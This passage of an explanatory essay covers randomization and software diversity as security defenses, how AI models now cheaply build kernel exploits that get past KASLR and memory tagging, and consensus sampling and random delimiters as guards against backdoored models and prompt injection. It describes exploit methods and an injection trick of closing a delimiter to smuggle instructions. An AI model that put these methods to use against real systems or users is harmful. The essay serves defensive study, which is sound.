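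TASR also leaves a program's data where it is, so an attacker who learns where a program keeps an important setting can change it later, however often the code has moved. Moving the data too would take much longer, because every pointer to it would need correcting, and a large program may have millions of pointers to data but only hundreds to code. C programs also convert freely between data pointers and ordinary numbers, which makes it impossible to tell reliably which values need correcting.

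The fixed data can even help an attacker run code. An attacker who knows where the program stores a code pointer may be able to make another part of the program fetch the pointer from there and call it. The pointer will still work because TASR corrects it each time it moves the code. This attack is much weaker than chaining gadgets because it can reach only functions and return addresses that the program already has pointers to.

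Shuffler may have a similar weakness. A function keeps its position in the hidden table when its code moves, so an attacker might be able to copy that position and reuse it, as Rudd and colleagues did with trampolines. They did not test their attack against systems that re-randomize running programs.

TASR does not stop JIT-ROP in a browser, where Snow and colleagues first demonstrated it. The malicious script runs inside the browser's process, so it can read memory, build a chain of gadgets and start the attack without any input or output that would make TASR move the code. Bigelow and colleagues proposed treating each exchange between the script and the browser's engine as input or output, but left that for future work.

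## How much did randomization raise the cost of attacks?

Attackers have found ways around every form of randomization described so far, but each imposes a burden that an attack on a fixed layout does not. The attacker may have to find another bug, put more skilled work into the exploit, or accept that it will fail on some machines. AI is now reducing these burdens, some more than others.

### A second bug, skilled time and reliability

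Needing a second bug to leak addresses shortens an exploit's useful life. Suppose each bug has a 50 percent chance of going unfixed for a year. If fixes are independent, an exploit that needs two bugs has a 25 percent chance of still working at the end of the year, and one that needs four has about a 6 percent chance. Local attackers can often use a side channel instead of a second bug.

Attackers can sometimes do extra work instead of finding a leak. Google Project Zero (2026) described an exploit for Google's Pixel phones that began with a bug corrupting one kernel object. If KASLR had been effective, the researcher would have had to find another type of object with a pointer in exactly the right place, put it where the corrupted object had been, and find a use for overwriting whatever it pointed to. The researcher considered this possible but tedious, and skipped it because the Pixel's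 kernel data is at a predictable address.

Randomization also makes exploits less reliable, since a wrong guess about an address can crash the target. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that attackers may get only one attempt at a target, so stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. A good address leak, such as one from a timing attack on KASLR, removes most of this unreliability.

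### What field data cannot separate

Comparing how many Windows vulnerabilities attackers exploited before and after Microsoft introduced ASLR would not isolate its total effect, because other changes could also have reduced the number. Windows Vista, the first version with ASLR, also had a hardened heap and ran Internet Explorer with reduced privileges. Over the same years, W^X, stack canaries and automatic updates became more common, and many attackers turned to other software.

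A count of the real exploits that bypassed ASLR would include only attacks that somebody caught and would omit those abandoned because of ASLR. A high count could mean that ASLR is weak, or only that it is now so common that every successful exploit has to get past it. Individual cases are easier to interpret. The attackers who used CVE-2026-20805, the Windows flaw that revealed only an address, must have thought the address was worth some effort to get.

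*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers switch defenses on or off for each target while keeping everything else the same. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. An AI agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the bug, and must turn this into an exploit that runs unauthorized code.

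With the defenses off and a two-hour limit, the best agent exploited the intended bug in 157 of the 898 cases (17 percent), and the next best exploited it in 120. Wang and colleagues found that turning the defenses on reduced success substantially but not to zero.

Even comparing all defenses on with all defenses off does not isolate randomization, because each type of target has two defenses. Ordinary programs have ASLR and stack canaries, V8 has ASLR and a sandbox that confines damage to one region of memory, and the kernel has KASLR and limits on what unprivileged programs can reach. The benchmark has a separate switch for each defense, so researchers could use it to measure ASLR alone.

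### What Mythos Preview could exploit

The strongest agent in that test used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, in which the model produced 181 working exploits for bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. On the same task, Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, also found that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit software.

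The Firefox result shows how much less skilled labor an exploit now needs, but it is weak evidence about randomization. The target was a test program imitating the part of Firefox that runs a page's scripts, without the browser's sandbox or other extra layers of defense.

The ExploitBench benchmark is more informative because it replays each exploit on several random heap layouts, so an exploit that hardcodes a leaked address fails. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 bugs. For one of these bugs, the public exploits depended partly on luck, while the model's exploit worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed the model's approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. A method that takes an expert too long may be practical for a model,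 and it can make an exploit more reliable.

On Linux, Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits that chained two, three or sometimes four bugs to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. In one chain, the first bug defeated kernel address-space layout randomization (KASLR), another let the model read an important kernel object, and a third let it write to memory that the kernel had already freed. The model also found many memory-corruption bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layers of defense but do not say how much KASLR contributed.

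The model did take over a FreeBSD machine remotely, through a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the system's file-sharing service. FreeBSD randomizes the memory addresses of ordinary programs but loads its kernel at a fixed address, so the model could look up the addresses of its gadgets in advance. The compiler had also left out the stack canary, because FreeBSD's compiler settings add one only to functions with certain types of buffer. The model's chain of 20 gadgets was too long for one request, so it split the chain across six requests.

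The server in this attack accepted the malicious requests only if they contained an identifier based partly on the machine's ID and the time it started, which left up to 2^32 possibilities. Mythos Preview found that another kind of request, which needed no password, made the server reveal the machine's ID and roughly when the service had started. A few guesses were then enough, and leaks weaken ASLR in the same way.

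The contrast between Linux and FreeBSD fits the view that randomizing a kernel helps against remote attackers, but does not prove it, because the bugs were different and the FreeBSD code also lacked a canary.

### Is KASLR friction or a hard barrier?

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between friction, which makes an attack tedious, and hard barriers, which block it. They count KASLR and W^X as hard barriers. They expect friction to protect much less against attackers who use AI, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly and many copies can work at once.

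The case for KASLR is that an attacker who can write anywhere in kernel memory still needs to know where to write. If the target offers no way to learn an address and a wrong guess crashes the machine, repeated guessing does not help. The attacker then needs another bug, which may not exist.

The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail both got past KASLR without much trouble. In one, the model never needed a kernel address because the attack depended only on which page of physical memory came next. The bug let a program change a bit exactly 4,096 bytes beyond the kernel data it was supposed to change, which put the bit on the next page. The model filled memory in a pattern that made that page likely to be one of its own page tables, where one bit in each entry controls whether the program may write to a page. It then made a system program's file writable in memory,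 replaced the start of the file and ran it with root's privileges. W^X did not stop this attack either, since the system ran the altered file as it would any other program.

The other exploit began with a bug that let a program read a single byte of freed memory. The model turned this into a way to read many kernel addresses, one byte at a time. On Intel machines, Linux keeps a copy of a table of pointers at a fixed address. The model read eight bytes from that table to get a pointer to a known routine, then calculated the kernel's position with one subtraction.

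The model had more trouble finding its own data in the kernel, because Linux randomizes that data's location separately and another defense blocked the model from reading most of the objects that could have revealed the location. It eventually found the pointer it needed on the kernel's stack, where the processor had briefly saved it. The model then used a different bug to gain root privileges.

Both bugs had been public and patched for more than a year, and both exploits needed a permission that well-secured machines usually deny to ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues had given the model 100 known Linux bugs. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of them.

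KASLR therefore reliably blocks an attack only if the attack needs a kernel address and the attacker cannot read or measure one. Many remote attackers may be in that position, but local ones rarely are, because they have timing attacks, fixed tables and bugs that work by position. AI also makes it cheaper to find the extra bug that leaks an address. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. Defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find, but until they do, an attacker may need only computing time to find a leak that once took an expert weeks.

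### The price of an exploit, and of the next one

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) measured these prices on Android with a publicly available OpenAI model. The system started with public fixes to the Linux kernel and looked for bugs that an ordinary Android app could trigger. It reproduced 38 bugs and produced working exploits for 17. With Android's normal defenses on, each exploit had to start from an app with no special permissions, gain root privileges and switch off SELinux, Android's system of access rules. The table gives the prices of these exploits and of Mythos Preview's two Linux exploits.

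| Task | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|
| Linux exploit that changes one bit | Under $1,000 |
| Linux exploit that reads one byte at a time | Under $2,000 |
| Android exploit, median of the 17 successes | $321 |
| Android exploit, average including failed attempts and screening | $1,692 |
| Adapting an Android exploit to a newer build of the same kernel branch, median | $12 |
| Adapting an Android exploit to a neighboring kernel branch, median | $33 |

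One Linux exploit took half a day and the other just under a day, and the median Android exploit took 14.3 hours. Carlini and colleagues estimate that in the past a skilled researcher would have needed days or weeks to turn a published bug into an exploit.

KASLR was on but largely ineffective on these Android devices, so the figures do not measure how well it works. The kernel's data was at predictable addresses on both the virtual device and the Pixel phones, as Project Zero had shown. The agents still had to find objects that the kernel creates as it runs. Attackers normally leak an address before they attack, but five exploits first damaged or switched off SELinux, a step that needed only a predictable address. This gave them access to debugging tools that revealed the other addresses.

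In one of the five, the bug could only reduce a number in memory by one. The agent used it to change SELinux's setting from one to zero, looked up the address of a process's permissions with a debugging tool, and used the bug again to grant that process every permission.

However, finding addresses cost money. Each attempt had a budget of $1,250, and 14 of the 38 ran out before producing a working exploit. In most of those 14, the agent had built part of an attack but could not make it work without help from the test machine, such as debugging tools that held a race condition at the right moment or revealed pointers after each restart.

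Randomization had little effect on the reliability of the finished exploits. Shehada and Qian ran each one ten times on fresh virtual devices, and the median success rate was 90 percent. The two least reliable exploits succeeded in three of ten runs and one of ten. Their failures came mainly from races that the exploit had to win and from other activity in the kernel.

The cost of adapting an exploit matters most for software diversity. Kernel builds are variants of a sort, since their code and data are in different places and some of their objects differ in size. All 34 attempts to move an exploit to another build succeeded. For a newer build of the same branch, the agent often needed to change little more than constants such as addresses. The average cost was about $65 for the same branch and $183 for a neighboring one. These averages were well above the medians because some cases were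 much harder, and the most expensive cost $838.

Forrest and colleagues had expected custom-made attacks to be worthwhile only against high-value sites. At $65 a machine, they are worthwhile against many more sites. Mass attacks would still be expensive. Tailoring an exploit to each of the 75,000 machines that Slammer infected would cost about $4.8 million, while Slammer's author needed only one version.

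This calculation assumes that the attacker can study every variant. The agents had the source code of each new build and a test device running it, which attackers can also get for a public Android release. But attackers cannot easily get the equivalent for a layout generated randomly on one machine and kept secret. To adapt an exploit to that machine, they would first need to leak its layout.

Completing an attack can be difficult even with a suitable bug. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) gave an agent running Kimi K3, an openly available model, two published macOS bugs, one of which leaked kernel memory. Over five days, the agent learned to overwrite four bytes of kernel memory and worked out the kernel's random position on nine boots, but it never gained root privileges.

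Address randomization delayed the agent for days, even though it already had a bug that leaked memory. After each boot, the agent had to find the address of data it had placed in the kernel. On its quiet virtual machine, the leak nearly always returned memory that nothing had used, and only about one boot in five left useful traces. The agent expected the leak to work much better on a real computer with more activity. This evidence comes from a single attempt, described by the agent itself.

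### Checking a random tag

Memory tagging adds a check that ASLR lacks. ARM's Memory Tagging Extension gives every 16 bytes of memory a four-bit tag (16 possible values) and stores a matching tag in the unused top bits of each pointer. Whenever a program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the access fails and the program normally crashes.

Suppose a program frees a block of memory with tag 5 and later reuses the space. The system gives the new block another tag, perhaps 12. If an attacker tricks the program into using the old pointer, the check fails because the pointer still has tag 5. Knowing the block's address does not help without the tag. The system can also give neighboring blocks different tags, so a simple overflow from one into the next always fails.

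A four-bit tag gives little protection against guessing. An attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing one tag and a 1 in 256 chance of guessing two in a row. If a worm needed one tag and tried once on each of 75,000 machines, it would take over about 4,700 of them, compared with about one under PaX's 16-bit ASLR. Tagging therefore depends heavily on what happens after a wrong guess. In the kernel, a failed check crashes the whole machine, which makes repeated guessing slow and obvious.

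Apple built its version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, into the M5 and A19 processors, together with other defenses. In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt macOS kernel memory on an M5 with this protection on. The exploit gave an ordinary user root privileges on macOS 26.4.1. One of Calif's researchers found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. The AI model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif considered Apple's protection hard for the model to bypass by itself and credited human experts with the bypass.

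Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* later described the two bugs, which were the same ones Suiche's agent tried to exploit. Both occur when a Mac connects to a malicious file server. One makes the kernel expose memory it has not cleared, so an attacker can read its previous contents. The other makes the kernel treat a number chosen by the attacker as a pointer.

Calif did not explain in either post whether the exploit guessed the tags, leaked them or avoided the check. Guessing seems to have been unnecessary. One bug leaks memory, and a leaked pointer can include its tag as well as its address. The other bug lets the attacker supply a complete pointer. The exploit may also have targeted memory where the check did not apply. Calif described it as "data-only", meaning that it changed the kernel's data without diverting the processor to other code. That rules out an ordinary gadget chain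 but does not show how the exploit dealt with the tags.

### Could AI make diversity cheap?

AI may also make defense easier. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) list four reasons why moving-target defense and software diversity remain rare. Changes have to come faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds. Few people have the necessary expertise in compilers, runtime systems or networks. A scheme designed for one system rarely suits another. Balancing security against speed and compatibility is also hard. They argue that AI agents could analyze a system, generate variants of it and schedule the changes within the system's operating limits.

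Ciocarlie and colleagues offer no experiment to support this, but it is plausible where the obstacle is skilled labor. An agent that can repair builds and adapt tools to particular programs could make research systems much easier to use, including the re-randomization tools that Ahmed and colleagues could not get to compile or run properly.

Compilers already generate variants easily, and using AI to generate them would not remove the other work, such as signing and patching each copy. It could also add work. A diversifying compiler makes only changes that should preserve what the program does, but a model that rewrites code more freely may change its behavior, so the defender would have to test every variant or prove that it is equivalent to the original. A language model is also too slow to rewrite a program every 50 milliseconds, so it would have to prepare variants in advance or leave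 the frequent changes to a tool like Shuffler.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug it fixes. AI can now turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, which makes it more useful to hide fixes among random changes, as some diversity schemes do. Hiding them in the compiled program would not have stopped Shehada and Qian's system, which read the fixes in Linux's public source code. In the eight cases where Shehada and Qian could measure the full delay, those fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. Shortening that delay would protect users from these exploits without any program variants.

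## Can diversity protect a system without keeping a secret?

Randomization stops working once an attacker learns the defender's layout, key or tag. N-variant systems avoid this weakness by running several variants on the same input while a monitor compares their behavior. Cox and colleagues built the variants so that no attack in a given class can succeed against all of them with the same input, even if the attacker knows exactly how they differ.

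### Two variants with no address in common

In the simplest case, a server runs as two variants of one program. One uses only addresses whose first bit is 0, and the other uses only addresses whose first bit is 1. On a 32-bit machine, this puts one variant in the lower half of the address space and the other in the upper half.

Suppose an attacker wants to overwrite a return address so that the program jumps to a certain function. The function is at hexadecimal address 08049000 in the lower variant and 88049000 in the upper one. Both variants receive the same input, so the attacker has to choose one address for both.

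| Address in the attacker's input | Lower variant | Upper variant |
|---|---|---|
| 08049000 | Jumps to the function | Crashes |
| 88049000 | Crashes | Jumps to the function |

One variant uses only addresses that start with 0 and the other only addresses that start with 1, so no address works in both. When one variant crashes, the monitor stops the other before it can send output or change a file, and then restarts both. Reading the source code, leaking a pointer or guessing repeatedly does not help the attacker. The same reasoning applies to a chain of gadgets, since each link is an address.

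The two layouts differ by a single bit. With ASLR, one random bit would let half of all attacks through. Here one bit is enough because the defense works even if the attacker knows it.

Cox and colleagues also adapted instruction-set randomization. They put a tag in front of every instruction, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other, and software checked and removed the tags just before the instructions ran. Injected code can carry only one of the tags, so at least one variant rejects it even if the attacker knows both.

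An attacker can still crash the server repeatedly. Cox and colleagues count that as a success for the defense, because an attack that could have stolen or altered data now only interrupts the service.

### What the argument assumes

Cox and colleagues state two properties that the variants must have. To compare variants whose memory differs, they define a rule for each variant that translates its state into the state of the original program. The lower variant's rule changes nothing, while the upper variant's rule flips the first bit of every address.

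"Normal equivalence" means the translated states match at every step as long as nobody is attacking. "Detection" means that if the variants start from matching states, any input that compromises one makes another do something the monitor recognizes as an alarm. If both properties hold for a class of attacks, the monitor will detect every attack in that class.

Normal equivalence fails if a program's behavior depends on which variant is running. For example, if a program chooses its path based on the first bit of a variable's address, an attacker could steer the variants into different parts of the program, then send an input that the lower variant passes to a vulnerable function and the upper variant handles harmlessly. Neither would crash, so the monitor would not detect the attack. Few sensible programs use addresses this way, but clocks, process numbers and other details of the machine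 can also make variants diverge.

The monitor must also check all relevant behavior and be protected from the attacker. In an early prototype, the variants ran on separate machines, and the monitor released a response only if the other variant had produced one of comparable length. An attacker could have corrupted the server's data without changing the length of any response.

Cox and colleagues therefore moved the monitor into the Linux kernel. A program must make a system call to the kernel to read a file, send data or affect anything else outside its own memory. The modified kernel makes each variant wait until the other makes the same call with matching arguments. For ordinary input and output, it performs the operation once and gives both variants the result. It prevents a variant from starting a different program or sharing writable memory with the other, since either would let a compromised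 variant escape the comparison. A bug in the kernel could still defeat the system.

The guarantee is strongest for an idealized system. For real programs, Cox and colleagues relied on informal arguments that the variants stay equivalent between system calls, because checking every instruction would be far too slow.

### Overheads, false alarms and gaps

Cox and colleagues measured the Apache web server on a machine with one Pentium 4 processor.

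| Setup | Response time, light load | Throughput, heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Apache | 2.35 ms | 9.70 MB/s |
| Two variants, separate addresses | 2.77 ms | 5.06 MB/s |
| Two variants, tagged instructions | 3.02 ms | 3.55 MB/s |

Separating the addresses added just 18 percent to the response time of a lightly loaded server, because such a server spends most of its time waiting for disks and networks, and the kernel performs those operations only once for both variants. Under heavy load, throughput fell by almost half because the processor had to do all the computation twice. A machine with several processors could run the second variant on an idle one, but a busy server has no idle processors.

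Some ordinary programs would trigger false alarms. If a program switches between its own threads without involving the kernel, the threads may run in a different order in each variant and produce different sequences of system calls. Signals, which are messages that can interrupt a program at any moment, cause a similar problem because they may reach the variants at slightly different points. An attacker can also use timing differences to make the variants diverge. Cox and colleagues suggested controlling the scheduling more tightly but had not done so.

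Separating the addresses does not stop attacks that never supply a complete address. If a buffer sits just before a variable that records whether the user is an administrator, an overflow reaches that variable in both variants, because the buffer and the variable are the same distance apart in each. An attacker who overwrites only the last byte or two of a pointer leaves its first bit unchanged, so the altered pointer may be valid in both variants. If a login routine accepts an empty password, both variants accept it because they come from the same source code.

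Defenders can cover more kinds of attack by adding variants, but they cannot simply give two variants several differences. Cox and colleagues require that, for each class of attack, some pair of variants differ only in the property that exposes that class. Covering five classes with this arrangement takes six variants, one unchanged and one for each property.

Later systems extended the idea to data. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues developed variants that expose a class of data-corruption attacks. For example, one variant could store user ID numbers normally and the other with their bits flipped. If an attacker overwrote both with the same bytes, the variants would read different user IDs.

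Other researchers have built related systems, called multi-variant execution environments. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019), by Polinsky, Martin and colleagues, uses variants to protect cloud web servers that an operator regularly replaces with fresh copies. Replacement alone may not remove an attacker, because a compromised server can write malicious data to permanent storage that a fresh server may then read. A setting, m, lets administrators balance the strength of protection against the computing resources used.

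Comparison can also reveal a compiler that secretly adds malicious code to the programs it produces, including new versions of itself. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) uses a second, trusted compiler to build the suspect compiler's parent from source code, then uses the result to rebuild the suspect compiler. If certain assumptions hold and the rebuilt compiler matches the original bit for bit, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies.

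### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Variants made from one program share its logical mistakes. N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, might catch such mistakes if the teams do not all make the same ones. Reliability calculations often assumed that the versions would fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

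Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

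Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with multiple failures.

Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first had also failed.

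Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the students had followed a casual process and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process, with explicit diversity requirements and rules that isolate teams and control their communication.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that Knight and Leveson had isolated their programmers in the same way as their critics, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with available failure rates. The critics' later study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 other programs, developed by a method close to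 the critics', also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing about independence, but student programs of a few hundred lines cannot show how often large professional systems fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not have prevented many of the shared failures.

Several versions can still be better than one. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while at least two programs in a group of three failed on about 0.004 percent. Voting made failure roughly 18 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made it more than 600 times rarer, so assuming independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 35.

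That error matters most where failure could kill people. American aviation rules call for critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing one computer for a billion hours would take 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

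Defenders can use competing products that already exist instead of writing new versions. Baudry and Monperrus describe an intrusion detector that sent a month of a university's web traffic, about 800,000 requests, to three different web servers and compared their responses, raising few false alarms. Another system submitted suspicious files to several antivirus programs and detected 98 percent of 7,220 malicious samples.

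Competing products behave somewhat differently even when nobody is attacking, so the monitor must tolerate some differences, and an attack may fall within that tolerance. But competing products may also catch logical flaws that mechanically produced variants all share. Cox and colleagues suggested combining the approaches by running two Apache variants with separate memory addresses alongside a different company's web server.

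### Can different AI models serve as variants?

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun using them to write many programs from one specification. A developer can also give the same task to several models and compare their answers. As with human teams, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

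Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
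|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

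Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to pick them too. If the answer key contains errors, accurate models will also appear to share mistakes when they are right. We can't tell from the figures how much of the agreement comes from similar training, but shared mistakes do the same damage to someone relying on a vote whatever their cause.

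*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured that damage with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but it was not possible to tell which one from the vote.

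A monitor in an N-variant system stops when the variants disagree, rather than taking a vote. Under this rule, a wrong answer would have got through on at most 1.6 percent of the legal questions, because a wrong answer is unanimous only if all 15 models are wrong. But the system would also have given no answer whenever even one model was wrong and the others were right.

Requiring agreement is harder when models write freely. Two models given the same harmless email will write different replies, so an exact comparison would raise a false alarm nearly every time. If a third model judges whether the replies are close enough, it may share their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked as correct wrong answers they would have given too.

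An attacker can also search for an input that fools every model, which makes an attacker more dangerous than a difficult exam question. Suppose prompt injections succeed against each of two models 10 percent of the time. If the successes are independent, an injection fools both models only 1 percent of the time. If every injection that works on one model also works on the other, an injection fools both 10 percent of the time, and the second model adds no protection.

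Real attacks can transfer well between models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) notes that current models are often vulnerable to "universal" jailbreaks, inputs that get past the safety training of many models, whoever trained them. The paper does not measure how often this happens. The rates at which models make the same mistakes on exams cannot substitute for that measurement, because the reasons a model resists an attack may differ from the reasons it answers a question correctly.

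The two-variant argument of Cox and colleagues works because they chose a difference that makes every complete address invalid in one of the two variants. Models from different companies differ in many ways, but all are built to follow instructions in ordinary language, so nothing ensures that an instruction one model follows will fail on another.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues offer a guarantee for groups of models, but it differs from that of an N-variant system. Their method, consensus sampling, returns an answer only if enough models could plausibly have written it. They designed it for harms nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a well-hidden flaw in a long program or a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture.

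A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Consensus sampling uses these probabilities from k models, of which the user assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Ask all k models how probable that answer was.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
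4. If the answer is rejected, try again, up to R times in total. If every try fails, give no answer.

The table shows invented probabilities for three models, two of which the user assumes are safe.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 95% |
| Hidden flaw that only C would write | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0006% |
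| Harmful answer to a jailbreak that works on all three | 40% | 45% | 50% | 94% |

The method nearly always rejects the hidden flaw, even though nobody has recognized it as a flaw. It usually accepts the harmful answer in the last row, because all three models are likely to write it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. On each try, the method proposes a given answer with a probability equal to the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these divided by the average of all k. The chance that it both proposes and accepts the answer is therefore the average of the s lowest, which can't be higher than the average for the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe answers gives the bound for one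 try, and R tries multiply it by at most R.

If the two safest models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing something harmful in response to a prompt, and R is 10, the combined risk is at most 10 in a million. This bound holds for any definition of "harmful", even if an attacker completely controls the third model and knows how the method works.

The bound depends on the safest models' risk for the particular prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect consensus sampling to help more against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k - s of the models to get past the method. A universal jailbreak or prompt injection, however, raises the risk of all the models at once, which raises the bound.

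### The price of abstaining

Consensus sampling often returns no answer if the safe models would give different answers. Kalai and colleagues measure how similar the models are by their overlap. For two models, they take the lower of the two probabilities for each possible answer and add these up. The overlap ranges from 0, for models that never give the same answer, to 1, for identical models.

With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R tries is at most 0.9^R, which is 90 percent for one try and 35 percent for ten. Lowering this limit to 1 percent takes 44 tries, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

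An overlap of 0.2 may be optimistic for long answers, because small differences in wording or punctuation accumulate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless models may overlap very little. They expect more overlap when the range of answers is narrow, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest training models to stay close to a common reference model. This conflicts somewhat with the usual case for diversity, because the method needs models that write alike when they are safe but do not share dangerous behavior.

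Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 prompts for pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It returned no picture at all for 37 percent of prompts when allowed one try, but always returned a picture when allowed four.

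This test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third was not designed to imitate their probabilities. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as about 12 percent. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the method works as expected, not as a test against skilled attackers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If every try fails, it uses the models' probabilities to choose one of the rejected answers and returns that. The paper compares the two methods in simulations where an attacker controls some of the models.

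| Simulation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| | Never abstains | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models work together | Original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| | Never abstains | 68% | 32% | 0% |

When the new method gave an answer, the answer was more likely to come from a safe model than when the original method gave one. But the new method also returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often, because it answered questions on which the original would have given no answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than no answer.

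The new method's guarantee is also weaker when models overlap little. Its bound on risk adds the chance that every try fails, multiplied by the chance that the answer the method then picks is unsafe. If all ten tries fail 99 percent of the time, nearly all the risk comes from that final choice, which the bound barely limits.

For AI agents, the risk also accumulates, because the limit applies to each answer separately. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a risk of at most 10 in a million, could have a total risk of up to 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents and repeated interactions for future work. Developers would also need access to the probability that each model assigns to any answer, including answers another model wrote.

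## Does randomizing the format of an agent's prompts stop injection?

The closest counterpart to ASLR in an AI agent is a random marker around untrusted text. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of its tools as one stream of text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that only the text itself separates instructions from data, so the model must infer which passages have authority.

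Suppose a developer encloses every incoming email in the same pair of symbols and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker can put the closing symbol in an email and write instructions after it, which then appear to be outside the email. If the developer chooses the symbols at random, the attacker does not know which closing symbol to write.

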